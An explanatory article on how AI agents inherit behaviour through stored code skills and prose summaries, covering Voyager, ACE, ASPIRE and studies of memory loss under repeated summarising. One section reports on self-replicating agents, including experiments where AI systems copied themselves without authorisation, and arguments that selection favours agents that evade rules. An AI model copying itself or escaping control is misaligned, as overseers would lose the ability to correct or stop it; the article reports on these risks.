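# What AI agents inherit through stored code and through written summaries

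## How an agent passes on what it has learned

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses the next action. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, any memory and the rules of operation. Agents do long pieces of work such as programming and bookkeeping, and much of this work recurs in similar form, so a later agent can do it better if it starts from what an earlier one found out. A lineage is a series of agents or agent sessions in which each receives stored material from an earlier one. This material includes code, which the later agent can run, and prose, which it has to read and interpret.

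People often assume that agents pass on behaviour faithfully through code but only loosely through prose. Testing this requires knowing where in the process behaviour is lost.

### Why an agent forgets

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. What an agent learns while working stays in its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. This text includes the agent's instructions, its earlier steps and the output of its tools. The next session starts with the same weights and a fresh context window. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

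Retraining the model after each job is impractical because nobody can update its parameters quickly, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) add in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* that the routines an agent needs depend on tools, interfaces and house conventions, which change faster than developers retrain. Loading every known procedure into the context window at the start of each session is also impractical, because each added instruction gives the model more text to process and most of that text is irrelevant to the task.

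An agent can also forget during a single job. When its working history outgrows the context window, many harnesses apply compaction, in which a model replaces the history with a shorter summary that usually loses some detail. So an agent may inherit from its earlier self much as it inherits from a different agent.

### What an agent can leave behind

The simplest record an agent can leave is a log of what happened. Prose memory is more useful. It is stored natural-language text that a later agent reads, such as reflections on a failure, notes about a customer, summaries, or standing instructions. An agent can also leave a code skill, which is a stored program that a later agent can call or run. A skill library is a searchable collection of skills kept between tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds one out of working programs.

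Even a tool definition, a very technical kind of record, is part code and part prose. It gives the name of an operation, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the operation accepts. Software can check a call against the list of inputs, and the model reads the description to judge whether the tool fits the situation.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally, as four components, S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C determines whether the skill suits the present situation and goal. The policy π maps observations and history to actions. The termination condition T determines when the skill has finished, and the interface R lets the agent or other software call it. By contrast, a tool is a single operation with no internal decisions, a plan normally serves only one session, and an episodic memory records what happened without a procedure for acting on it.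 Under their definition, π can be written instructions, a program, a learned controller or a mixture, so a reader can't tell from the word "skill" alone whether a later agent will run the record or read it.

Mixtures of code and prose are now common, and the best-known format is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. According to *Skillware* (Fan and Lan, 2026), this file holds metadata and written instructions, and the folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and other material such as templates. An agent loads the folder in stages. It reads the metadata first so that it can find the skill, loads the full instructions into its context window only once the skill is active, and opens the supporting files when the work requires them. Several widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, can load such folders, and Fan and Lan collected 138,133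 distinct SKILL.md files associated with 20,556 code repositories. A typical skill uses prose to describe when a calculation is needed and a script to carry it out exactly.

### Writing, copying and use

An agent passes on what it has learned in three steps: writing, copying and use. Writing turns the agent's experience into a record, copying passes the record to another agent or session, and in use the record affects what the later agent does. Fidelity is how closely the result of a step matches what went into it, and it can be high at one step and low at another.

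Hu and colleagues divide the life of a memory in a similar way. A formation operator F turns the products of a session, such as tool outputs and partial plans, into candidate memories. An evolution operator E merges these into the existing store, where it may combine duplicates, resolve conflicts and discard entries of little value. A retrieval operator R selects the memories relevant to the present task, and the agent's policy then chooses an action from its current observation, the retrieved memories and the task description. F belongs to writing and R to use. E is better counted as a new act of writing than as storage, because it changes the content of what the agent stored.

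An agent can lose useful information when it records what it has learned, whether in code or in prose. After six hours of work, it cannot usefully pass on everything, so it selects, and it may select badly. Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without stored skills. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents generated for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. They attribute the drop to heuristics that were wrong or too specific. Because the comparison concerns who wrote the skills, it is evidence that the writing matters a good deal, but it doesn't show whether code or prose is the better form.

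Written notes and programs are both stored as files, which a computer can copy exactly. Barring a hardware fault, the hundredth copy of a note matches the first byte for byte, just as it would for a Python script. If a lineage's notes drift from one generation to the next, either an agent rewrote them or successive agents read the same words differently.

Agents and people rewrite programs too. Fan and Lan cite a study by Gao and colleagues, who traced 3,709 cases of skill reuse in public repositories. Developers copied a skill and then adapted it to local conditions, mostly by adding material, while its purpose stayed comparatively stable.

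Stored code and written notes differ most when they are used. An interpreter executes a program, which gives the same result whenever its inputs and environment are the same, unless it draws random numbers or consults the clock. A note has an effect only through a model. Fan and Lan say the meaning of written instructions depends on the task, the model, the rest of the context, the available tools and the permissions in force. They separate the stored instructions from the behaviour that follows, so that nobody takes a description of a skill as evidence of what an agent does with it. The model's output is also often partly random, so the same agent can act differently on the same note in two runs.

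Stored code still depends on interpretation. In most skill libraries, the model decides whether to run a program after reading its name and a short description, so a flawless program with a vague description may go unused or be run on a case it doesn't fit. Programs also depend on things outside themselves, such as a library version, a web address, or the layout of a form. When these change, even an exact copy of the program can fail. Jiang and colleagues therefore include revision and retirement in the life of a skill.

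### One rule, stored twice

Suppose an agent enters invoices into a company's accounts. An invoice from a supplier called Harlow bears the date 03/04/2026, and the agent takes this for 4 March. Later it meets another Harlow invoice dated 25/03/2026, which can only mean 25 March, and it corrects the earlier entry to 3 April. It then stores what it has learned in two forms. One is a function:

```python
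from datetime import date

def harlow_invoice_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The other is a sentence in a notes file: "On Harlow invoices the day comes before the month; one was dated 25/03/2026."

An agent loses some information when it writes down what it has learned, whether as a function or as a summary, but copying either one loses nothing more. A function specifies the whole procedure, including the type of value it returns, but leaves out the evidence behind it. A summary keeps the evidence but doesn't fix the output format, so one reader may enter "3 April 2026" and another "2026-04-03".

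For another invoice dated 03/04/2026, the function returns 3 April every time. An agent given the sentence will very probably reach 3 April too, but it could overlook the sentence among two hundred others.

If Harlow starts writing "3 April 2026" in full, the function finds no slashes to split on and stops with an error, while an agent with the note has no difficulty. If Harlow instead shortens the year and writes 03/04/26, the function returns a date in the year 26 without an error, which is worse because nothing draws attention to the mistake. A model that reads the same invoice will almost certainly take the year to be 2026. If Harlow installs American billing software and writes 3 April as 04/03/2026, the function returns 4 March. An agent that follows the note to the letter makes the same mistake, but it could notice that the goods on the invoice left the warehouse on 2 April.

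Rewriting does a different kind of damage. Some sessions later, an agent tidies the notes file and shortens the entry to "Invoice dates put the day first," dropping the supplier's name. Even if the shorter sentence is always copied exactly, later agents that trust it will misread invoices from American suppliers. The same thing can happen to the function if an agent renames it `invoice_date` and moves it to a shared folder. The code would still run as before, but agents would use it on invoices it wasn't written for.

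The American invoices are an example of transfer, the effect of a stored record on tasks other than the one it came from. Transfer can be harmful, as it is here. A record with high fidelity in use can transfer badly because it does the same thing everywhere.

### When stored records can evolve

If many agents leave records and some records spread more than others, the whole collection can change in a direction that no single agent chose. Biologists call this kind of change selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for it from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must propagate at higher rates than others (differing success). Selection can act only on heritable variation, which here means differences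 between agents that their successors also show.

None of this requires genes, or even exact copying. Hendrycks counts it as retention when one agent imitates another, or when developers reuse an old design in a new system. He rests the point on the Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It can be written as

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

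Here z is the value of the trait in one individual, w is the number of successors it leaves, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between the individual and its successors. W and Z are the population averages of w and z. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term measures how the trait changes from one generation to the next during transmission.

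Ten agents hold versions of the invoice note, five with Harlow's name and five without. Agents whose note includes the name make fewer mistakes, so the company copies each of their notes to three new agents and each of the other notes to one. Fifteen of the twenty new agents have the name, so its share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. (W is 2, the covariance is 0.5 and the last term is zero, which gives a change of 0.25.) If a model instead rewrites each note as it is passed on and drops the name one time in three, only ten of the twenty have it. The last term is then −0.5, which cancels the effect of selection. As Hendrycks maintains, selection can operate with only some resemblance, but whether an advantage accumulates depends on how much resemblance there is. The same arithmetic explains the limit on copying errors in programs that replicate.

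There is a further difference from ordinary biology, where what a parent learns does not pass into its genes. An agent's notes and programs are things that it acquired during its life, and its successors can have them at once. Inheritance of this sort is often called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare it mathematically with two alternatives. In their model each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment rewards the first with probability p and the second otherwise. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction f of its members that choose the first action equals p. For any other f, the growth lost in each generation is

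p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then ask how many generations pass before this loss becomes small. If each lineage's f never changes (the Darwinian case), the population improves only as the better lineages outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. If individuals learn and pass on what they learned, this initial rarity no longer matters. Adaptation is faster still when agents generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best, provided that learning is effective enough. If the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, extra variants only make the agents adopt it sooner. Individuals in this model inherit a single number, so the result applies to how fast a lineage can adapt but doesn't show what difference it makes to store the behaviour as code or as text.

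### Agents that copy themselves

In the invoice example, a company decides which notes to copy, so it also decides what counts as success. Some researchers worry about agents that copy themselves without human control. For those agents, success would mean making more copies, whether or not the copies were useful to anyone.

Hendrycks gave an early and full statement of the argument. He argues that competition pushes companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI agents and to adopt whichever agents perform best. An agent under the rule "don't get caught" has more options than one under the rule "never break the law", so it will often do better and its design will spread. Hendrycks calls the resulting traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent's information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He adds that AI generations could be very short,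 so a lot of selection could happen before people noticed.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, took up the theme in a 2026 paper on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from uncontrolled "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

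Their opponent in that exchange, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing genetics, and that today's AI systems are domesticated in the same sense. For him, the main question is whether an AI system's behavior affects how many copies of it there will be. He holds that a deployed language model that appears to deceive someone gains nothing by it, because its propagation doesn't depend on the outcome. This seems a strong point about model weights, but it is weaker for notes and programs in a lineage, because a record that helps its users may well be copied more even if the weights never change. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the dispute is largely about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the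 line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to govern until someone can measure when a system has crossed it.

As of late 2026, the evidence for evolving populations of AI agents consists of tests and warnings. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation, and add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". In October, Zhou and Freeman reported for the AI company Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), that some models could complete the whole process of self-replication in simplified evaluations. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, and Zhou and Freeman think these models may be months away from the full ability. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026),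 critics reply that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and do not show self-replication. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes break-ins and breakouts by AI agents as having already happened and full escape as still hypothetical. Even if an escaped agent copied itself, the copies would form an evolving population only if they differed in ways that their own copies kept, and if those differences affected how many copies followed.

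## A library of working programs: Voyager

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 play the computer game Minecraft by writing programs, and kept the programs that worked. Minecraft sets no goal. Players gather materials and craft tools that give them access to better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. The game is a good test of inheritance because later tasks repeat most of the steps of earlier ones. GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so everything Voyager learned was in its library of programs and its list of completed and failed tasks.

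### How a function enters the library

Voyager works in a loop. GPT-4 first proposes a task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings and record so far, aiming to discover as many different things as possible. It then writes a JavaScript function for the task. Its prompt contains some basic human-written functions, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and the five stored skills that seem most relevant. The prompt also includes instructions to write reusable code that checks for the items it needs.

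The harness runs the function in the game and returns two kinds of feedback. The interpreter reports invalid code. For example, when GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the interpreter reported that there was no such item, and GPT-4 switched to a wooden axe. The game functions report how far a valid program got, such as that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, then reads the agent's state and judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a change and the first instance tries again. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.

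Once the critic approves the function, the harness adds it to the library. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, describes the function in at most six sentences. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines this suggestion with the latest feedback from the game and retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match the combined text.

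### A function that calls an earlier one

One of the stored functions, `craftWoodenPlanks`, turns a log into planks. In simplified form it reads:

```javascript
async function craftWoodenPlanks(bot) {
  const log = findLog(bot);          // the kind of log the agent has, if any
  if (!log) await mineWoodLog(bot);  // an earlier skill
  const planks = planksFrom(log);    // oak log gives oak planks, and so on
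  await craftItem(bot, planks, 1);
}
```

The call to `mineWoodLog` runs code that Voyager already had, so GPT-4 didn't have to work out again how to find and cut wood. Other skills build on earlier ones in the same way: `smeltFiveRawIron` calls `craftFurnace`, and `catchFiveFishSafely` calls `craftFishingRod`.

The function also has a bug. It checks the inventory for a log before it calls `mineWoodLog` but doesn't check again afterward. An agent that starts without a log therefore mines one, tries to craft planks of an undefined kind, and fails. A second call works because the inventory now contains a log. The agent presumably already had a log when the critic approved the function. Exact copying preserves the bug, and any later function that calls this one can fail in the same way.

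Some of the functions are also narrower than the prompt required. `smeltFiveRawIron` always smelts five pieces, and it assumes the agent has coal.

### What the library added

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations (rounds of writing code), 3.3 times as many as the earlier methods that Wang and colleagues adapted to the game. These results come from three runs per condition with the first public version of GPT-4. One of the earlier methods, Reflexion, has the model write reflections on its failures. Reflexion also lacked Voyager's way of choosing tasks, so its poor result isn't evidence that stored code works better than prose. Controlled comparisons of the two forms came later.

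Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Voyager one at a time. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items discovered by 93 per cent, and removing the critic cut it by 73 per cent. Without the library, Voyager kept pace at first and then levelled off. It reached wooden, stone and iron tools after an average of 7, 9 and 29 iterations, compared with 6, 11 and 21 with the library. Only the full system made a diamond tool, and it did so in one run of three, so the evidence for this last step is weak.

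To test inheritance more directly, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, an agent that splits a goal into subgoals and had not helped write the functions. The table shows the average number of iterations, with successful runs out of three in brackets.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
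|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with library | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT without library | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |

AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts with the library and in none of twelve without it, so the functions were somewhat useful to an agent that hadn't written them. But Voyager succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts without the library. For Voyager, the library mainly saved time, reducing the number of iterations by between about a fifth and a half. The rest of the agent seems to have mattered more for success. AutoGPT had no critic, for instance, and counted a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error.

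### Exact functions and inexact descriptions

AutoGPT received exact copies of Voyager's functions, but the descriptions used to find them can be inexact. GPT-3.5 writes these descriptions from a prompt that includes an example description of a function that mines eight cobblestones. Even this example omits a condition that a later agent might need to know. According to it, the agent explores until it finds stone and then mines it. In the code, the search stops after a fixed time even if the agent has found no stone, and the function then tries to mine anyway.

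The descriptions were still good enough for finding functions. In a test with 309 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2 per cent of the time and in the top five 96.5 per cent. GPT-4 then saw the code of all five skills and decided whether to call any of them or write something new. *Muscle Memory for Agents* (2026) points out that the model has to make such choices within its context window, even though the skills run outside it.

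A later Minecraft system shows more clearly how much depends on the model. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave its agent a ready-made library of 40 basic and 183 composite functions. Some of these came from Voyager, as Li, Luo and colleagues note in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems. A composite function obtains any required items the agent lacks, so `mineDiamond` calls `craftIronPickaxe` if the agent has no iron pickaxe. The library's code obtained a diamond within fifteen minutes in all 120 trials.

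Liu and colleagues ran their agent on a small 8-billion-parameter model that, without the library, was "largely incapable" of producing code that would run. Stored code can therefore give an agent abilities it couldn't have written for itself. But on tasks that required several functions in a sensible order, results with the same library varied widely between models. GPT-4o hoed farmland in five out of five attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model in two, and Baichuan2-7B, another small model, in none.

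### A library that only grows

Voyager adds functions to its library but doesn't edit old ones. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) reports a rerun of its method with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three training runs produced libraries of 615, 909 and 1,707 functions, and one library outgrew the model's context window. With the normal number of zombies in the world, the agent did no better with its library than with the basic functions alone.

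The poor quality of the functions was a problem as well as their number, since showing the agent only the most recent ones didn't help, however few it saw. Voyager couldn't amend its code for collecting wood when a zombie got in the way, so it wrote a new function for each encounter, such as `collect_wood_log_avoid_front_zombie`. Each new function repeated much the same fighting code. SpeedRunner, a rival method in the same experiments, wrote that code once and let its other functions call it.

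### Checking a skill before storing it

The large drop without the critic suggests that which skills go into a library matters at least as much as how they are stored. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from SkillsBench, where only one of five configurations improved with skills that the agents wrote for themselves. They contrast these skills, which had not been repeatedly tested, with Voyager's, which had to work in the game before they were added to the library.

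Voyager's test still relied on a model's judgement. The game determines what is in the inventory, but the critic decides whether that counts as success, and it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof of killing a spider. Such a mistake discards a good skill, but accepting a failure is worse because later agents build on it. Li and colleagues describe a robot agent that calibrated its own success detector on sixteen episodes. The detector then reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91 per cent of those cases. The agent saved these results in memory as facts, and its run scored 4.6 per cent, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

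*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent robot system developed by a team that includes several people who worked on Voyager, has a stricter test. One agent writes and debugs a control program, then proposes its repair as a skill. The repair enters the library only if a fresh agent can reproduce it from the proposal alone, on some of the same starting positions, so anything the first agent knew but didn't write down can't help the repair pass.

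Most of what ASPIRE stores is prose. An entry describes the failure, when to apply the repair and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Prose can therefore be tested in practice too, although the test covers both the note and the model that reads it, and a weaker model might fail with the same note. Such tests seem worthwhile. RoboBridge, another robot system that stores mainly text, normally replaces an entry only if the new version does better in trials. Li and colleagues report that without this step, its success rate fell from 83 to 69 per cent on one set of tasks and from 94 to 63 per cent on another.

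Lu and colleagues measured how much the library helped on ten long tasks that were new to the agent, each with two kinds of variation. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote one program per task and had no chance to debug it. Average success was 4.7 per cent with an empty library and 30.5 per cent with one built from 90 earlier tasks. Li and colleagues point out that enlarging the library can also do harm. In one version of a task with a stove and a coffee pot, success fell from 68 to 26 per cent when the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90. This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single program and the agent's programs vary widely. In three repeat runs on other tasks, its success at opening a drawer was 0, 100 and 0 per cent.

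The library matters less when a strong model can debug its own work. On ten shorter tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6 per cent without a library and 97.0 per cent when it carried one from task to task. The newer Opus 5.5 scored 99.2 per cent without a library and 97.0 per cent with one.

ASPIRE's notes also helped where stored functions would have failed. Lu and colleagues transferred three skills from simulation to a real two-armed robot. Its body and commands were different, so the simulator's programs wouldn't have run on it unchanged, and an agent using GPT-5.5 had to write new ones. With the relevant note, the agent's program lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without the note, and the agent needed about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to get its first success. On a drawer task, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the note and in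 none without it.

Other recent systems store both notes and programs. *HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot system with one library of repair notes and another of the code they refer to. The system files each note under the step where the failure occurs, such as grasping or placing, so an agent doesn't have to find it through a description of the whole task. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Voyager's loop to traffic simulation and stores each skill as a SKILL.md folder of written instructions and scripts. Its agent accumulated 150 skills in about 80 hours, and still finds them through their descriptions. The skills and a store of written knowledge together raised success on new tasks by up to 25 percentage points, but they did not help every model.

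A skill that passes a test once may later stop working. ASPIRE checks an entry only when adding it to the library, and Lu and colleagues warn that some entries may become outdated or misleading. Nobody knows how quickly stored code goes out of date. Li and colleagues found no robot study that deliberately changed the camera, the robot or its commands and measured how much of a code library still worked.

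## What repeated summarising loses

Reflexion, which did poorly in Voyager's comparison, is an early and simple form of inheritance through prose. Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced it in 2023. An agent that fails a task writes down why it thinks it failed, and reads the note before its next attempt. For example, an agent that ran out of steps while searching a house for a mug might write that it should check the kitchen cupboards before the bedrooms.

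Each of these notes comes directly from a recent failure. Over time, an agent collects more notes than it can usefully read, so many systems have a model condense them, then condense the result again after more work. A detail lost from one version is missing from all later ones.

### Rewriting the whole memory

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated apps for things like email and files. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps strategies and snippets of code in one text and has a model rewrite the whole text at every step. By step 60 the text had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without any memory.

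Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Lack of space can hardly explain it, since leading models could already read more than 100,000 tokens at once. The method stores code as well as advice, but storing a procedure as code doesn't protect it if a model rewrites the text that contains it. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

Zhang and colleagues describe a milder fault they call brevity bias, a drift towards short, general instructions. They cite a 2025 study of prompts for writing software tests, in which Gao and colleagues found that repeated revision kept producing near-identical advice, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". This advice is sound, but a model would follow it without being told.

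The proposed remedy, ACE, makes small additions to the agent's memory instead of rewriting it in full. The memory is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model first draws lessons from what happened, then turns them into a few new entries in a separate call. Ordinary software adds these to the list, so the model never has to reproduce the old entries to keep them. From time to time, the software compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

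ACE beat earlier methods by an average of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks. Several changes contributed to this gain, including the small additions and the separate step for drawing lessons. The drawback is that the list keeps growing, as Voyager's library did.

### Lost facts and forgotten rules

Two experiments from 2026 measured the losses more directly. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented facts about drugs, such as how strongly a compound binds to a particular target. The model condensed the list 36.7-fold, to about 3,000 characters. Zahn and Chana then asked it 20 questions. It answered 8 correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12, a loss of 60 per cent.

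The result came from only 20 questions in a single run, so it is consistent with a true loss of anywhere between about 40 and 80 per cent. The true loss was probably at the top of that range or higher, because 3,000 characters have room for about 55 of the facts as originally written, and it is hard to see how the summary could have held 800. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test with four models, none answered more than 5 per cent of the questions correctly after a 20-fold reduction. No short text can hold 2,000 unrelated numbers, so the experiment measures the limits of space more than how well models summarise.

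Their second experiment is closer to real work. They planted 20 project decisions in a conversation of 88 turns, mentioning each decision once. For instance, the client had vetoed the Redis database after an incident, and the software had to retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. A model summarised the conversation, the work continued, and the model summarised again. Averaged over five runs, 91 per cent of the decisions survived the first round, 62 per cent the second and 46 per cent the third. The total reduction in length also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of greater reduction.

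When asked for a missing fact, the model acknowledged the gap. Nothing prompted it to look for a missing decision, and Zahn and Chana report that it went back to the usual choice and carried on as confidently as before. Prohibitions seem especially vulnerable, because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it has no record of. Developers can guard against this by enforcing such rules in the harness's code.

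Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed individual facts through 50 simulated conversations. In one case, the user mentions in session 4 that they are loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, and never brings it up again. After every session, GPT-6 Luna combines its old summary and the new conversation into a new summary. Its instructions require it to preserve the user's preferred brands word for word and limit the summary to about 2 per cent of the length of the history.

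At session 8, the line naming VelvetEssence as the user's favourite brand stood 40 per cent of the way through the summary. By session 30 it had moved to 93 per cent. When a summary ran well over the limit, the harness prompted the model for one more rewrite and then, if necessary, cut off the end. It cut between 159 and 630 words in every session from 31 to 35, and during those sessions the brand disappeared from the summary after surviving about 25 rewrites. When the researchers asked for the user's favourite at session 45, the agent named a different brand. Such losses were common with this combination of method and model, which had lost 56 per cent of the tested facts by session 50.

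Zhu and colleagues also tried a notebook that the model edits entry by entry. GPT-4o mini wrote down VelvetEssence as the user's preferred store. From session 12, the agent answered the cosmetics question with a neighbour's brand, although the original note was still there. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. Separate entries are therefore not enough to prevent a collapse if the model can delete any number of them.

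### What a summary tends to leave out

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, express the general problem in terms of information theory. If X is the history, Z a summary of it and A the answer to some later question, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the history did, and a summary of the summary can't add any back. The two sides are equal if the model drops only what nobody will need, but it has to choose before it knows the question.

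Petrov and colleagues, whose company makes a structured alternative to prose memory, argue that summaries keep the main story but lose exact values, rejected options and negations. They don't measure this, and none of the experiments described here measures which kinds of detail disappear first. Studies of long tasks do show that losing such details causes failures.

Summaries can get exact values wrong as well as omit them. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces failed runs back to particular lines in summaries. In one run, the agent had to add up the money a user had sent to roommates. The summary put one roommate's total at $531, which didn't match the transactions the agent had seen, and the agent used the wrong figure in its answer. In another, the summary contained an invented instruction to verify and report a transaction, so the agent submitted a number although the task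 called for no answer. An agent may go back and check when a value is missing, but it can't tell from the summary alone that a value is wrong.

A record of failed attempts is most useful to an agent that tries the same problem many times. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, had agents improve machine-learning programs and code for graphics processors over 50 or 100 scored attempts, with a context of 32,000 tokens. They compared three ways of handling the history:

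- keeping only the latest attempts and dropping the rest
- keeping recent attempts and a running summary of the older ones
- writing a separate digest of every attempt, and letting the agent reopen the full record of any that seemed relevant

Across three models and two benchmarks, separate digests raised scores by an average of 8.6 per cent over dropping old attempts, while the running summary raised them by 0.3 per cent. Both used about 12,100 tokens of context on average, so the difference wasn't due to length. After the first tenth of a run, agents with separate digests set a new best score on 12.0 per cent of their attempts, compared with 9.7 per cent for those with a running summary and 10.2 per cent for those whose older attempts were dropped. The option of reopening full records may explain part of the advantage of separate digests.

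Tam and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lessons agents wrote for themselves. Deleting lessons the agent had stopped using improved scores by 4.1 per cent, while merging similar lessons improved them by 2.2 per cent. A merged lesson could lose the conditions under which it applied, much as the note about Harlow's invoices lost the supplier's name.

The current state of the work is harder to preserve than a list of facts. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, where an agent can usually look up again what it has forgotten. With room for 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, summarising the history still worked no better than dropping the oldest steps, and both did worse than keeping everything. This suggests that the summaries lost more than facts the agent could look up. Summarising was clearly better than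 dropping the oldest steps only when space was tightest, solving 72.8 per cent of tasks compared with 42.2 per cent.

Min and colleagues then looked at the moment when an agent has finished and only needs to stop. In the tightest setting, agents that could see their last few steps word for word stopped 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent for agents that saw a summary. They also restored the same moment in 590 cases and let the agent continue with and without the new summary. The agent's first action failed about 11 percentage points more often with the summary. Their explanation is that a series of actions and results shows an agent where it is, and a description of past progress and future plans makes this harder to tell.

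*T1* (2026) reports similar effects from an accident in the training of another agent. Mismatched settings made 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary fail, which left the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already done, and the average number of turns per task rose from 22 to 30.

### Progress stored in files

Losses are smaller when the work itself leaves a lasting record. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary and was allowed no more actions than the original run had used from that point. It solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks on average, and 68.5 per cent with the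 best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

This is a severe test because the coding tasks' histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which a harness would not normally need to compact, and a single detour could use up the remaining actions. The differences between kinds of task are more informative than the overall score. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Point at which the model summarised | Searching for information | Coding |
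|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9 | 64.0 |
| Half | 42.6 | 72.7 |
| Three quarters | 34.6 | 86.1 |

An agent that searches for information keeps its findings only in its context, so the later the model summarises, the more there is to lose. A coding agent has also changed the files in a repository, and those changes remain after compaction. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the history and giving the agent no summary. When they did this at the three-quarter point, agents that continued from the changed files solved 71.9 per cent of the coding tasks, while agents that restarted from the original files with the same few actions left solved 15.6 per cent.

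Adding a summary to the changed files raised the figure to 86.1 per cent. The summary still helped at that stage, probably because it could explain decisions, rejected alternatives and next steps that an agent can't easily work out from the files. At the one-quarter point it did not help, as agents solved 64.0 per cent of the tasks with a summary and 66.7 per cent without one.

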